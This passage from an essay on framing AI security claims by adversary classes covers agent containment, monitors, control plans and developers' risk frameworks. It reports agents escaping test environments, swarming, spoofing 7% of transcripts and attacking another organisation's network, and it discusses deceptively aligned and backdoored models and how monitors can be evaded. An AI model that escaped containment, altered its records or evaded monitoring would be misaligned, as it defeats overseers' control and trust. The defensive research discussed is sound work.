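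It is no longer safe to assume that test environments isolate AI agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that, with current systems, AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents wouldn't swarm and escape their test environments. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI reports that its recorded working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that growth picked up significantly after it responded to the incident.

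On the software company's scale, 1,200 cooperating agents are outside even class C, which allows 500 copies. This would be true even if each agent had only the skill of a typical professional and lost track of any job longer than an hour. A time horizon wouldn't show this, because METR tests one agent at a time and doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task. To measure coordination, a project has to test many communicating copies together and compare what they achieve with what one copy achieves in the same total working time. It should run that test on a network with no route to anyone else's systems.

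The project should also list every place where one agent can leave something that another can read, including shared files and test results. If it can't close or monitor them all, it should define the adversary as all the copies together, even when each is supposed to work alone.

The incident also shows that relying on agents' own records can be a problem. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A company that uses logs to check whether its agents are within their class needs to keep those logs where the agents can't alter them.

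### Signs that the claim has expired

A project should write down in advance which events would invalidate its claim, because otherwise people who depend on the system will find reasons to keep using it.

| What the project notices | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The review date passes without a new measurement | Treat the claim as expired until somebody has measured again |
| Someone plans to install a new model or add tools, copies, speed or permissions | Measure the new arrangement before using it for real work |
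| A measured ability, with its margin, reaches the class's limit | Reduce access, or use a barrier tested against the next class |
| The agent solves nearly every task in the test | Stop quoting an upper limit, and assume the next class until there is a harder test |
| A new model unexpectedly scores lower than the old one, or recognises tests more often | Widen the margin and compare other evidence of the same ability |
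| Agents cheat, alter records or communicate without permission | Stop them, preserve the records and investigate |
| A similar system gets past similar restrictions elsewhere | Check whether the claim relies on the assumption that failed there |

When a claim expires, the company may be able to keep using its agents by reducing their number, speed or access, all of which it controls and can change the same day. If 600 agents are too many for class C, running 400 brings them back within that limit, as long as the 400 can't recruit others. Skill is harder to reduce. The company can go back to the previous model, which is a good reason to keep it available, or require human approval for the actions an attack would need. If it can do neither and has no stronger barrier, it should shut the agents down until it has one.

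After an incident, the company also has to find out why the agents behaved as they did, since another copy of the same model may do it again. The Decoder reports that METR thinks independent investigators would need to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes. They could investigate more thoroughly by removing parts of the training data and checking whether the behaviour changes. That takes time, so a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

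Most companies that use AI agents did not train them and can't search the training data or repeat the training. The software company could supply its own records and ask the developer to do both. Until the company has an explanation, it should assume that every copy of the model can do what the agents did, and test its barrier again with a stand-in that starts with that ability.

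## Organise research by adversary class

Named adversary classes help the software company maintain its own barriers. In *The Historical Teams Framework for Alignment Research*, MadHatter also expects them to make research cumulative. No group of alignment researchers seems to have tried his remedy at scale. The case for it depends on how it would work and on what happened in two other fields that settled on a fixed adversary.

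### What a fixed opponent changes

Suppose two teams build monitors for AI agents. One monitor catches 95% of attacks by an agent with the skill of a typical professional, and the other catches 80% of attacks by an agent better than most experts. Nobody can tell from these figures which monitor is better. If both teams test against the software company's class B, using the same stand-in and tasks, a buyer can compare the results and a third team can see whether its own idea improves on them.

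A fixed adversary class also makes partial solutions useful. If a monitor withstands class A but fails against class B, a company whose agents are all in class A can still use it, though it is no use to someone who wants protection from every possible system. Researchers who want to extend the monitor to class B can start with the attacks that got past it.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a field without such a limit. Researchers who attack language models almost always allow any input, and some also let the attacker retrain the model. Rando and colleagues argue that this makes defences hard to compare, and they fear another decade of work without meaningful progress. Naming an adversary class would solve only part of the problem they describe, since companies also change their models without announcing it, and researchers have no formal definition of a harmful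 answer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also criticises vague definitions of success.

### Alice and Bob, with and without a class

One of the invented conversations in *Extreme Security* begins with Alice suggesting a tool that shows what an AI system is trying to achieve. Bob asks what happens if the system expected this and has modified itself so that its aims will change, without its knowledge, once nobody is watching. Neither of them has proposed anything they could test.

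Now suppose Alice begins by saying that her tool is for class B, whose members can read the company's code but can't change it. Bob objects by describing a system that has rewritten itself, which a class B agent has no permission to do. Alice can record his objection under class C and carry on.

Bob may then raise the better objection that training alone might make a model deceptively aligned, so that it cooperates only when it seems to be watched. Such a model could belong to class B, so Alice has to deal with it. She could train 50 models to switch aims on a hidden signal, mix them with 50 ordinary ones, and ask a colleague who doesn't know which is which to examine them with the tool. If the colleague identifies 45 of the 50 without flagging many of the ordinary ones, Alice has a partial result, and the next researcher can work on the five misses. A model that learned to switch by itself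 might be harder to detect than one trained to do it, so Alice should say how she made hers.

A researcher could abuse this by choosing a class so weak that it excludes every serious objection. Recording the excluded objections makes such abuse easy to spot. If all of Bob's objections are listed under class C and the company is about to install class C agents, Alice's tool does not meet the company's needs.

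### How cryptographers built a ladder

Cryptographers rank attacks by what the adversary can obtain. *On the Semantic Security of NTRU* (2025) describes the main levels. In a ciphertext-only attack, the adversary sees only encrypted messages. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the adversary can have any message encrypted. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the adversary can also have encrypted messages decrypted.

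With public-key encryption, anybody can use the encryption key, so every adversary can mount a chosen-plaintext attack. If a scheme always encrypts the same message the same way, an attacker who expects the message to be "yes" or "no" can encrypt both words and see which result matches the ciphertext. In 1984 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a method that adds randomness, so the same message produces a different ciphertext each time.

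Attackers who can obtain decryptions are harder to stop. Some schemes withstand them if the decryptions end before the attackers see the ciphertext they want to read, but fail if the decryptions continue afterwards. *Quantum Security of Cryptographic Primitives* (2017) gives an example in which the attacker may submit any ciphertext except the target. The attacker flips every bit of the target, submits the result, receives the secret message with every bit flipped, and flips it back. Moni Naor and Moti Yung published a scheme in 1990 that withstands attackers whose decryptions stop early, and in 1998 Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published a practical one that also withstands attackers who can continue.

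The research built on itself because the steps are nested. *Security Protocols in a Nutshell* (2016) explains that a scheme that withstands the strongest of these attacks also withstands all the weaker ones, though the reverse is not true. An engineer can therefore stop at the step that suits the product. For example, a secret-key scheme may not need to resist chosen-plaintext attacks if no attacker can get messages encrypted.

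Engineers can still misjudge which step they need. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that error messages from some web servers revealed whether a submitted ciphertext decrypted to something in the right format. This inadvertently gave attackers a kind of decryption, and after enough submissions they could recover the key to a recorded session. Theorists had already defined a class of adversary that can get ciphertexts decrypted, which gave engineers a target for the repair.

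Alignment researchers can copy cryptography's ladder of adversary classes more easily than its proofs. A cryptographer's proof, given its assumptions, covers every adversary in the class, including those using attacks nobody has thought of. Passing tests against class B is much weaker evidence that a monitor will withstand the whole class, so researchers who build on such monitors should expect some of them to fail.

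### Altered images and the wrong opponent

Research on altered images also had a fixed adversary and made measurable progress, but it is a less encouraging precedent. The attacker takes a picture that a neural network classifies correctly and alters it to cause a mistake. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as horses, ships and trucks. The attacker may usually change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

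Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks against an opponent of this kind. In such training, software searches for the permitted change that most increases the network's error on each picture, and then adjusts the network to classify the altered picture correctly. With *θ* for the network's settings, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label, *δ* for the change and *L* for the error, the aim is to choose *θ* to minimise

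the average over all pictures of max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), where no entry of *δ* exceeds 8/255 in size.

Mądry and colleagues called robustness against well-defined classes of adversaries an important stepping stone towards fully resistant models.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank these defences by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack. They mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The table gives the best defence published by the end of each year. The 2017 figures come from the 2020 edition of RobustBench and the others from a later one.

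| Year | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The value for 2024 is still the highest in that later edition. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for another 2024 model, while Croce and colleagues report 73.10%. Their figure may be lower because they aim to report the lowest accuracy that any known attack achieves.

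This is the kind of cumulative progress that MadHatter wants. Both columns rose together, and the shared test also exposed failures, such as three defences from 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracy below 0.3%.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would need changes too small for a person to notice, and found no compelling case. A common justification for studying such changes was that somebody might subtly alter a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but that person could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. People who stream a boxing match illegally don't mind if viewers notice that they have cropped the picture, and spammers create their images from scratch.

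Gilmer and colleagues also showed that the protection could fail under other rules. A defence by Mądry's group for handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it within the pixel limit. Its accuracy fell to 0% when Gilmer and colleagues changed the background without limit but left the digit readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also defeated it, with a median of six tries.

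An attacker who is free to choose the picture might not need to alter it. By Bunzel's figures, the best undefended networks classify 99.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so an attacker would have to submit about 200 random pictures, on average, to get a mistake. The most robust network in the table would take only about 16, which makes it the easier target for this attacker.

Another problem with the limit is that attacks within it sometimes change a picture's content, which they are meant to leave alone. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the 73.71% model, predict in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing power researchers use. In their small study, people scored about the same, because roughly a tenth of the altered pictures no longer fitted their original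 labels.

### When a limit is useful

The cryptographers' limits concern what an attacker has access to, which an engineer can check. If a server never decrypts text for strangers and never leaks anything about the result, an attacker can't get a decryption from it just by choosing to. The pixel limit concerns how much an attacker chooses to change each pixel. Nothing stops them from changing one by 9 steps or 200, and in Gilmer's examples they would lose little or nothing by doing so.

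A designer should ask how hard it would be for the adversary to exceed an assumed limit. A limit of 20 copies is useful if the company controls how many copies can run. Assuming that an agent can attack only through the code it submits is misleading if it can also write to the reviewer, since a persuasive message may be easier to produce than a clever program.

A test that limits the attacker too tightly can still reveal failures. Rando and colleagues describe resistance to small pixel changes as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A network that fails against tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who may make larger ones, so researchers can use the test to reject defences, but they were wrong to treat a pass as evidence of security. Gilmer and colleagues accept that clear rules helped researchers to build on each other's work. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had proposed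 small changes as a toy problem in the hope that its solutions would carry over to other problems. In practice, the best solutions trained networks directly to resist small changes and did not seem to protect against other kinds of attack.

Rando and colleagues add that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. Naming an adversary class lets researchers see whether they are making progress, even if the problem remains hard.

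### Use one class to prepare for the next

Denice, another character in *Extreme Security*, wants to catalogue what AI systems can do and use only the weaker ones to help solve the harder alignment problems. Bob objects that a helper might hide its full power until people rely on it. In terms of adversary classes, Denice's plan is for developers to use AI systems that a tested barrier can contain to build protection against the next class, and to move up only after testing that protection.

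The software company could have class A agents write thousands of attacks on its planned class B barrier, because it is easy to check whether an attack broke through. It should be more careful about asking them for a theory of why class B agents will be honest, since people may not be able to tell a sound theory from a plausible one. *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano's explanation of why he has gone back to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), warns that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" that only looks good in the short term.

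The safety of a staged plan depends heavily on whether people can recover from a failure. Suppose a plan has five stages, and the barrier at each has an independent 95% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the developers notice and reverse nine out of ten failures, the chance of an unrecovered failure at each stage falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of completing the plan safely rises to about 97.5%.

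The best argument against staged plans is that this ability to recover may disappear at the same stage that the barriers fail. Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he expects the failures to be correlated. Attempts to shape a model's aims could all fail if capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of how developers set up the training. Monitoring could stop working once people can't recognise a harmful action even when somebody points it out. An AI system that acts to avoid penalties would then have a reason to stop people from noticing the problem or regaining control, so MadHatter's second attempt at confinement might never happen.

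Christiano doubts that watching methods fail early on will show anyone how to fix them, because he sees no conceptual difference between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face for a reward and one that would try to take over a government.

Developers can reply that they choose how far apart the stages are. They could raise the number of copies first, then the speed, then the access, and test after each change. This works less well for skill, which may rise sharply with a new model. Developers can also approximate a larger gap in ability by weakening the defender.

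Christiano's estimate also leaves a 70–80% chance that existing methods could in principle last until AI is broadly superhuman. He explained in a comment that methods "break down" when developers can't get competitive work out of an AI system without a takeover, and that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do. Another commenter doubted that there were many methods to push. He thought most so-called alignment work was ordinary reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the behaviour they want, and that recent security incidents had been about equally common in all models even though their developers spent very different amounts on alignment. This was his impression rather than a count, but it is a reason not to treat the number of methods as a measure of safety.

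A staged plan therefore makes most sense for early stages, where a failed barrier means lost work or a damaged network that people can repair. Developers should identify in advance the first stage whose failure they couldn't reverse, and they should not enter it just because they passed the earlier ones. For that stage they need a method that doesn't depend on the system staying within a limit, and somebody has to start working on that method long before they get there. Christiano expects that buying time would give people months or years, and probably not decades.

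### Keep a portfolio

A funder or research manager can use classes to see what a group of projects covers.

1. Record each project's class, including the number of copies, speed, skill, longest task and access. If the researchers haven't stated one, ask them which adversary would defeat their method.
2. List the classes that matter over the next few years, and find those with no project. Count a class as thinly covered if all its projects rely on the same assumption.
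3. Go through the argument for each result and mark every step that uses a limit on the adversary. Only the parts with no such step should carry upward to stronger classes.

When the software company applies the last step to its check on false reports, it can keep the 1.2% chance from the random draw for stronger adversary classes. It has to justify the 3.8% for tampering again for each class.

The table applies the procedure to five lines of current alignment work. Most of the researchers haven't stated an adversary class in this form, so the middle column is partly inferred from what they say about when their methods would fail.

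| Project | Adversary it covers | What should carry upward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "bumpers", which catch misaligned models and retrain them | Early systems with roughly the abilities of human experts | Little, since the methods may start failing beyond that level |
| Monitoring and control | Systems whose harmful actions people can recognise when somebody points them out | Random audits and hardware limits, as long as the system can't tamper with them |
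| Research on how training shapes a model's aims | Unstated, but excludes models that play along with training however developers set it up | Unknown |
| Debate, as in the safety case by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues | AI research agents that debate an equally able opponent before a judge who is rarely wrong | Some of the proofs, but not the measured error rate of the judges |
| ARC's search for mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave | No stated limit on ability | Most of it, if the method works |

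None of the five entries gives the adversary's speed or number of copies. The Hugging Face incident showed how much the number of copies matters, so this is probably the first gap to fill. A manager could ask the monitoring team to repeat its tests with 500 communicating agents before paying for anything new.

Research also offers little protection against adversaries more capable than human experts. The bumpers are not meant for that range, monitoring may fail somewhere within it, and nobody knows how far into it the research on training will apply. That leaves debate, which depends on human judgement, and ARC's agenda. ARC hopes to explain why a network behaves as it does, use the explanation to predict how it will behave in new situations, and train it accordingly. Christiano thinks good explanations very probably exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder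 than training the network. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. A funder with money to spare should look for a project in this range that would still work if both debate and ARC's agenda failed.

The portfolio can also reveal faulty tests. Gilmer and colleagues call it a "hardness inversion" when a defence seems to do better against a strictly stronger attacker. A stronger adversary can always copy a weaker one, so this usually means the stronger attack got stuck or the testers didn't try hard enough. If a monitor catches 80% of class B attacks and 90% of attacks from the stronger class C, the manager should have the testers repeat the class C test before marking that class as covered.

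## Tell others what the claim covers

A research manager who marks class B as covered knows what the mark means, but a customer or regulator who reads "covered" does not. AI developers already use labels such as "High", "CB-2" and "SL4" to tell outsiders about danger and protection. Some grade a model's abilities and others grade safeguards, and their definitions may or may not specify the attacker and the harm. Readers can't compare two labels until they know what each one grades.

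### The attackers Anthropic includes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets four thresholds that each call for stronger protection. Two of them, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in documents about its models, concern chemical and biological weapons.

A model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them with catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 when it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon, one whose consequences could be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic imagines that the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and that perhaps a few hundred people have the rare expertise.

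Both labels grade how much the model adds, measured against a fixed attacker and a fixed harm. Anthropic grades attackers separately, when it recommends safeguards. At CB-1, developers should show that individuals and fairly small teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. At CB-2, the argument should also cover well-funded and well-staffed attackers. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at roughly RAND's SL4.

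SL4 is part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone, but readers could easily mistake it for a promise. For CB-2, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones, called ASL-3, to more kinds of use. It has described the ASL-3 safeguards on its products as mainly a response to attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise".

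The meaning of CB-2 has also changed. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, gives an earlier definition, under which a model only had to significantly help teams with moderate resources and expert support. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, and a model could now give such a team significant help and still fall short of CB-2 if it couldn't replace rare experts. Anyone who quotes a statement that a model is below CB-2 should therefore say which version of the policy the statement refers to.

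### The attackers it leaves out

In the policy it used until February 2026, Anthropic listed which thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop and which it didn't. The security had to stop criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It did not have to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with new combinations of attacks, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could build such attacks from zero-days.

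Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state in May 2025, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that the danger from known weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said that a jailbreak that works on everything is more likely to lead to such widespread use than a theft, and that few employees could carry out the theft. This argument is about harm and doesn't imply that the security would stop such an insider. It is also weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because a single theft would then give everyone an unguarded copy.

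The current policy mentions the exclusion of these insiders only in its list of past changes, where readers can easily miss it. Summaries lose more detail. One outside summary of an older version of Anthropic's policy describes the safeguards as protecting against theft by "on-state adversaries", apparently a misprint for "non-state". Even "non-state" would be wrong, because the security was also supposed to stop some state programmes, and Anthropic had excluded about ten non-state groups.

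### When the adversary is a model, or a pace

Anthropic's third threshold covers cases where the AI system itself is a possible adversary. A system reaches this threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Whether a model meets these conditions depends on where it is used. The same model might be past the threshold inside Anthropic, where it could tamper with the training of its successor, but not when it answers questions for a shop's customers.

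In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic presents the case against this adversary as eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that its threat modelling is sufficient. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as covert abilities being stronger than it believes or changing suddenly as models grow. Outsiders can dispute these claims one at a time, which they couldn't do if Anthropic gave only a single risk level. The report came out in August but describes the situation on 15 July, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) considers that a long gap at the current pace.

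The fourth threshold concerns automating research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a document for investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, because of the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. According to a document dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though the document called this assessment uncertain.

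Zinner explains that both statements can be true. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Someone who saw only the first announcement might think a product on sale had become more dangerous, while someone who saw only the second might think nothing had happened.

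The difference matters because Anthropic has promised an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold. If the company met the threshold through its pace, readers can't easily tell which model triggers the promise.

None of the four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks. A model below all of them could still be very good at breaking into networks.

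### High, Critical and RAND's numbers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, uses two levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it could open new routes. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also while it develops a Critical one.

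| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cyberattacks | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal |

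Like CB-1 and CB-2, these levels grade the model. The biological levels are mostly defined by who the model could help become dangerous, and the cyber levels by which targets' defences it could defeat, so "High" means different things in the two areas. In neither area does it indicate how difficult it would be to misuse the model with its safeguards in place.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5's filters block more. A label that covered only the underlying abilities would be the same for both, although an attacker faces different obstacles with each. FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but that result is evidence about the model with its filters and shouldn't be quoted as evidence about Mythos 5.

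The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework starts with a model's abilities and the harm they could cause, then recommends a security level from RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could add substantially to the harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of a research team.

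A reader can look up the attacker that each of these security levels is meant to stop, which isn't possible with "High". The levels can still surprise people, because a model that could help kill thousands of people may need only SL2, which doesn't cover insiders, while a model that speeds up research needs SL3. Each level indicates how strong a thief Google DeepMind thinks developers should be able to stop for that kind of model, not how much harm the model could do. The recommendation is for the whole field, as Anthropic's is.

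### Europe's Security Goal

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks developers to name attackers. Signing the code is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which is for developers of the most capable models, requires a Security Goal that states which threat actors the developer's security is meant to stop. These include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other actors the developer expects. The developer has to take account of its models' current and expected capabilities, and then put in place security that meets the goal.

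The code doesn't require the developer to state how strong these attackers are. One company could write "criminal groups and dishonest employees" and another "OC4 operations and senior engineers with full access", and both would have named outsiders and insiders. To compare them, a regulator has to ask each company how many people, how much money, and how much time it assumes each attacker has, and what access the attacker starts with. The answers would also show whether a company that names "insiders" has excluded sophisticated ones, as Anthropic did.

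The code exempts a model from these security duties if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little from stealing the exempt model.

The Security Goal concerns theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. The code's security measures list a model that copies itself out of the company as an insider threat, but the goal doesn't cover customers who misuse the product through its ordinary interface. The public may see little of the goal, since the code requires companies to publish summaries of their safety documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

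### SL5 and misaligned AI

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes protection against the strongest attackers on RAND's scale, the level that RAND judged impossible in 2024. The protected assets are:

- AI models whose abilities pass thresholds that the organisation has chosen
- research and software that would help an adversary to build similar models
- the inputs to these models, which an attacker could use to poison them or plant a backdoor
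- their outputs, which an attacker could use to copy or reverse-engineer them.

The goal is to keep these assets confidential, intact and available. A company that says it "meets SL5" may mean only the models it has chosen to protect at that level. A reader should ask which models those are.

The standard covers misaligned AI, treating a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as a separate kind of insider threat. But it protects only assets that belong to the AI company. A model could deceive a customer, or attack another organisation's network as OpenAI's agents did, without harming any of those assets. Evidence that the assets are protected is therefore not enough to show that people outside the company are safe from its AI.

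Readers also can't tell from the label how strong a misaligned model the company could contain, because AI agents don't fit RAND's classes of attacker. To cover misaligned AI, a company should write a second claim that states limits on the agents' number, speed and permissions, even if some of the same locks and monitors support both claims.

### Who is responsible for a stronger adversary

Nuclear regulators have spent decades deciding who should handle the attackers a plant doesn't have to withstand. They define a design basis threat, which describes the adversaries a plant's security must be able to defeat. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version includes well-trained attackers with inside help, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The commission keeps the details secret because attackers could use them to work out how much force they need.

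American rules also specify some of what the operator doesn't have to handle. Since 1967, operators have not had to design their plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. When the commission revised the design basis threat in 2007, it left out deliberate attacks with aircraft because it reasoned that other parts of the government, including the armed forces and aviation security agencies, were protecting against them. Since the commission identified who was responsible, anyone who doubts that this protection is good enough knows whom to ask about it.

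Documents about AI often don't say who will deal with the adversaries that a claim excludes. When a company excludes state programmes that target it, readers may assume that the government will stop them. But the government may not have agreed to do so, or may not know that the company is relying on it.

Anthropic has a partial answer for the strongest systems. It recommends that developers protect themselves against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Members of the regime would not count as threats to one another's weights. Protection would then depend partly on the agreement, so somebody would have to check that members keep to it, and the protection claim should lapse if they don't.

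The nuclear arrangement doesn't transfer completely to AI. A power station stays in one place, and a government can send soldiers to it. If a foreign state copies a model's weights, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back, so most of the government's help would have to come before the theft. The government could warn the developer about particular attackers, vet staff for sensitive jobs, or provide a protected site for the computers. The developer should write down which of these it has arranged. It should also say if nobody has accepted responsibility for an excluded adversary, because the government can fill that gap only if it knows about it.

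### How "withstands class 3" turns into "safe"

Suppose a developer announces that its storage for model weights "withstands class 3", meaning RAND's OC3. OC3 attackers have budgets of up to $1 million, a thousandth of the upper limit for OC5. The claim doesn't cover customers who misuse the model, or what the model might do by itself. Many readers would probably still take it to mean that the model is safe, or that its security scores three out of five.

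*Extreme Security* compares asking about the best possible security to asking about the best film. Both questions are incomplete until the speaker says whom the answer is for. The word "safe" is incomplete in the same way, and readers will assume it covers whatever worries them most.

A failure rate can also mislead when it covers a shorter period than the reader cares about. The software company's claim about false reports allows up to a 5% chance of defeat in any 30 days, but a customer who signs a one-year contract needs to know the chance over the whole year. If the chance were exactly 5% in each of 12 such periods, and the periods were independent, the chance of at least one defeat would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

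People also tend to assume that a safeguard is in place wherever the model runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where it wasn't. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. A statement about the filters on Anthropic's public products could have been accurate at the time without covering this route.

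Naming types of organisation is a poor way to state the limits of an attacker's abilities. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a report in which Anthropic says that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. One case is a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced software exploits. The report covers misuse that Anthropic detected on its own models, so it can't show how common such groups are. But it suggests that "everyone except states" now includes some attackers with abilities that readers would expect only states to have.

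An attacker's own skill may not reveal much about the danger they pose. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mapped a year of real attacks that used AI onto a standard catalogue of hacking techniques in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They questioned the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how much risk the attacker poses. A company should therefore count the AI tools an attacker can get as part of the attacker's ability, and state in its claim which tools were available when it tested the claim.

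### Does naming the adversary persuade people?

In *The Historical Teams Framework for Alignment Research*, MadHatter argues that the story of Napoleon's two exiles is more grounded in history than most alignment arguments, and so more likely to convince people who don't yet take AI safety seriously. He presents this and his claim that limited adversaries would spare researchers distress as his own impressions, without evidence.

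In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present-day harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This suggests that a short text can change how worried people are. But the headlines didn't compare adversaries of different strengths, so we can't infer whether people would find Napoleon more convincing than a god that reads minds.

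Researchers could test MadHatter's claim about persuasion by randomly assigning readers to two groups. One group would read a description of a barrier against a historical team, and the other would read the same description with an unlimited adversary instead. Both groups would then say how serious they think the risk is and which attackers the barrier would stop. With just under 400 people in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who take the risk seriously. The question about attackers matters because a description can persuade and mislead at the same time. For example, readers who know that Napoleon died on St Helena might conclude that people always win in the end.

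The claim about distress is harder to test. Researchers who choose to work on limited adversaries may have been less distressed from the start, so comparing them with their colleagues would not settle it. A fairer test would randomly assign newcomers to projects with or without a named class of adversary and survey both groups for burnout over several months. If the group with a named class reported less burnout, someone would still need to check whether its members had stopped thinking about stronger adversaries, which somebody has to prepare for.

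A project has reason to name its adversary even without either benefit, because the name lets outsiders check the claim. But it shouldn't choose Napoleon over a list of limits just because it expects Napoleon to be more persuasive or comforting.

### Rewrite a vague statement

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay its next major training run by at least six weeks, and described improvements to its security. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters to make it harder for hackers to steal model weights, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

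The "hackers" in "harder for hackers" could be amateurs or an intelligence service. The 18,000 fixes show effort, but readers can't tell how much they hinder an attacker without knowing how many flaws remain. If the search found 90% of the flaws, about 2,000 are left. If it found 99%, about 180 are left, and an attacker might need only one.

Anthropic has given more useful evidence about a different safeguard. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) sets a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. In October, Anthropic reported that it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system with bounties the company ran against its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. Readers can see who stood in for the adversary, which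 filters they attacked and when. Readers can also see that hundreds of bounty hunters may not match a state's full-time team, the kind of adversary Anthropic hopes eventually to stay ahead of.

A statement about the clusters could be just as specific. This one is for an imaginary developer, and all its details are invented:

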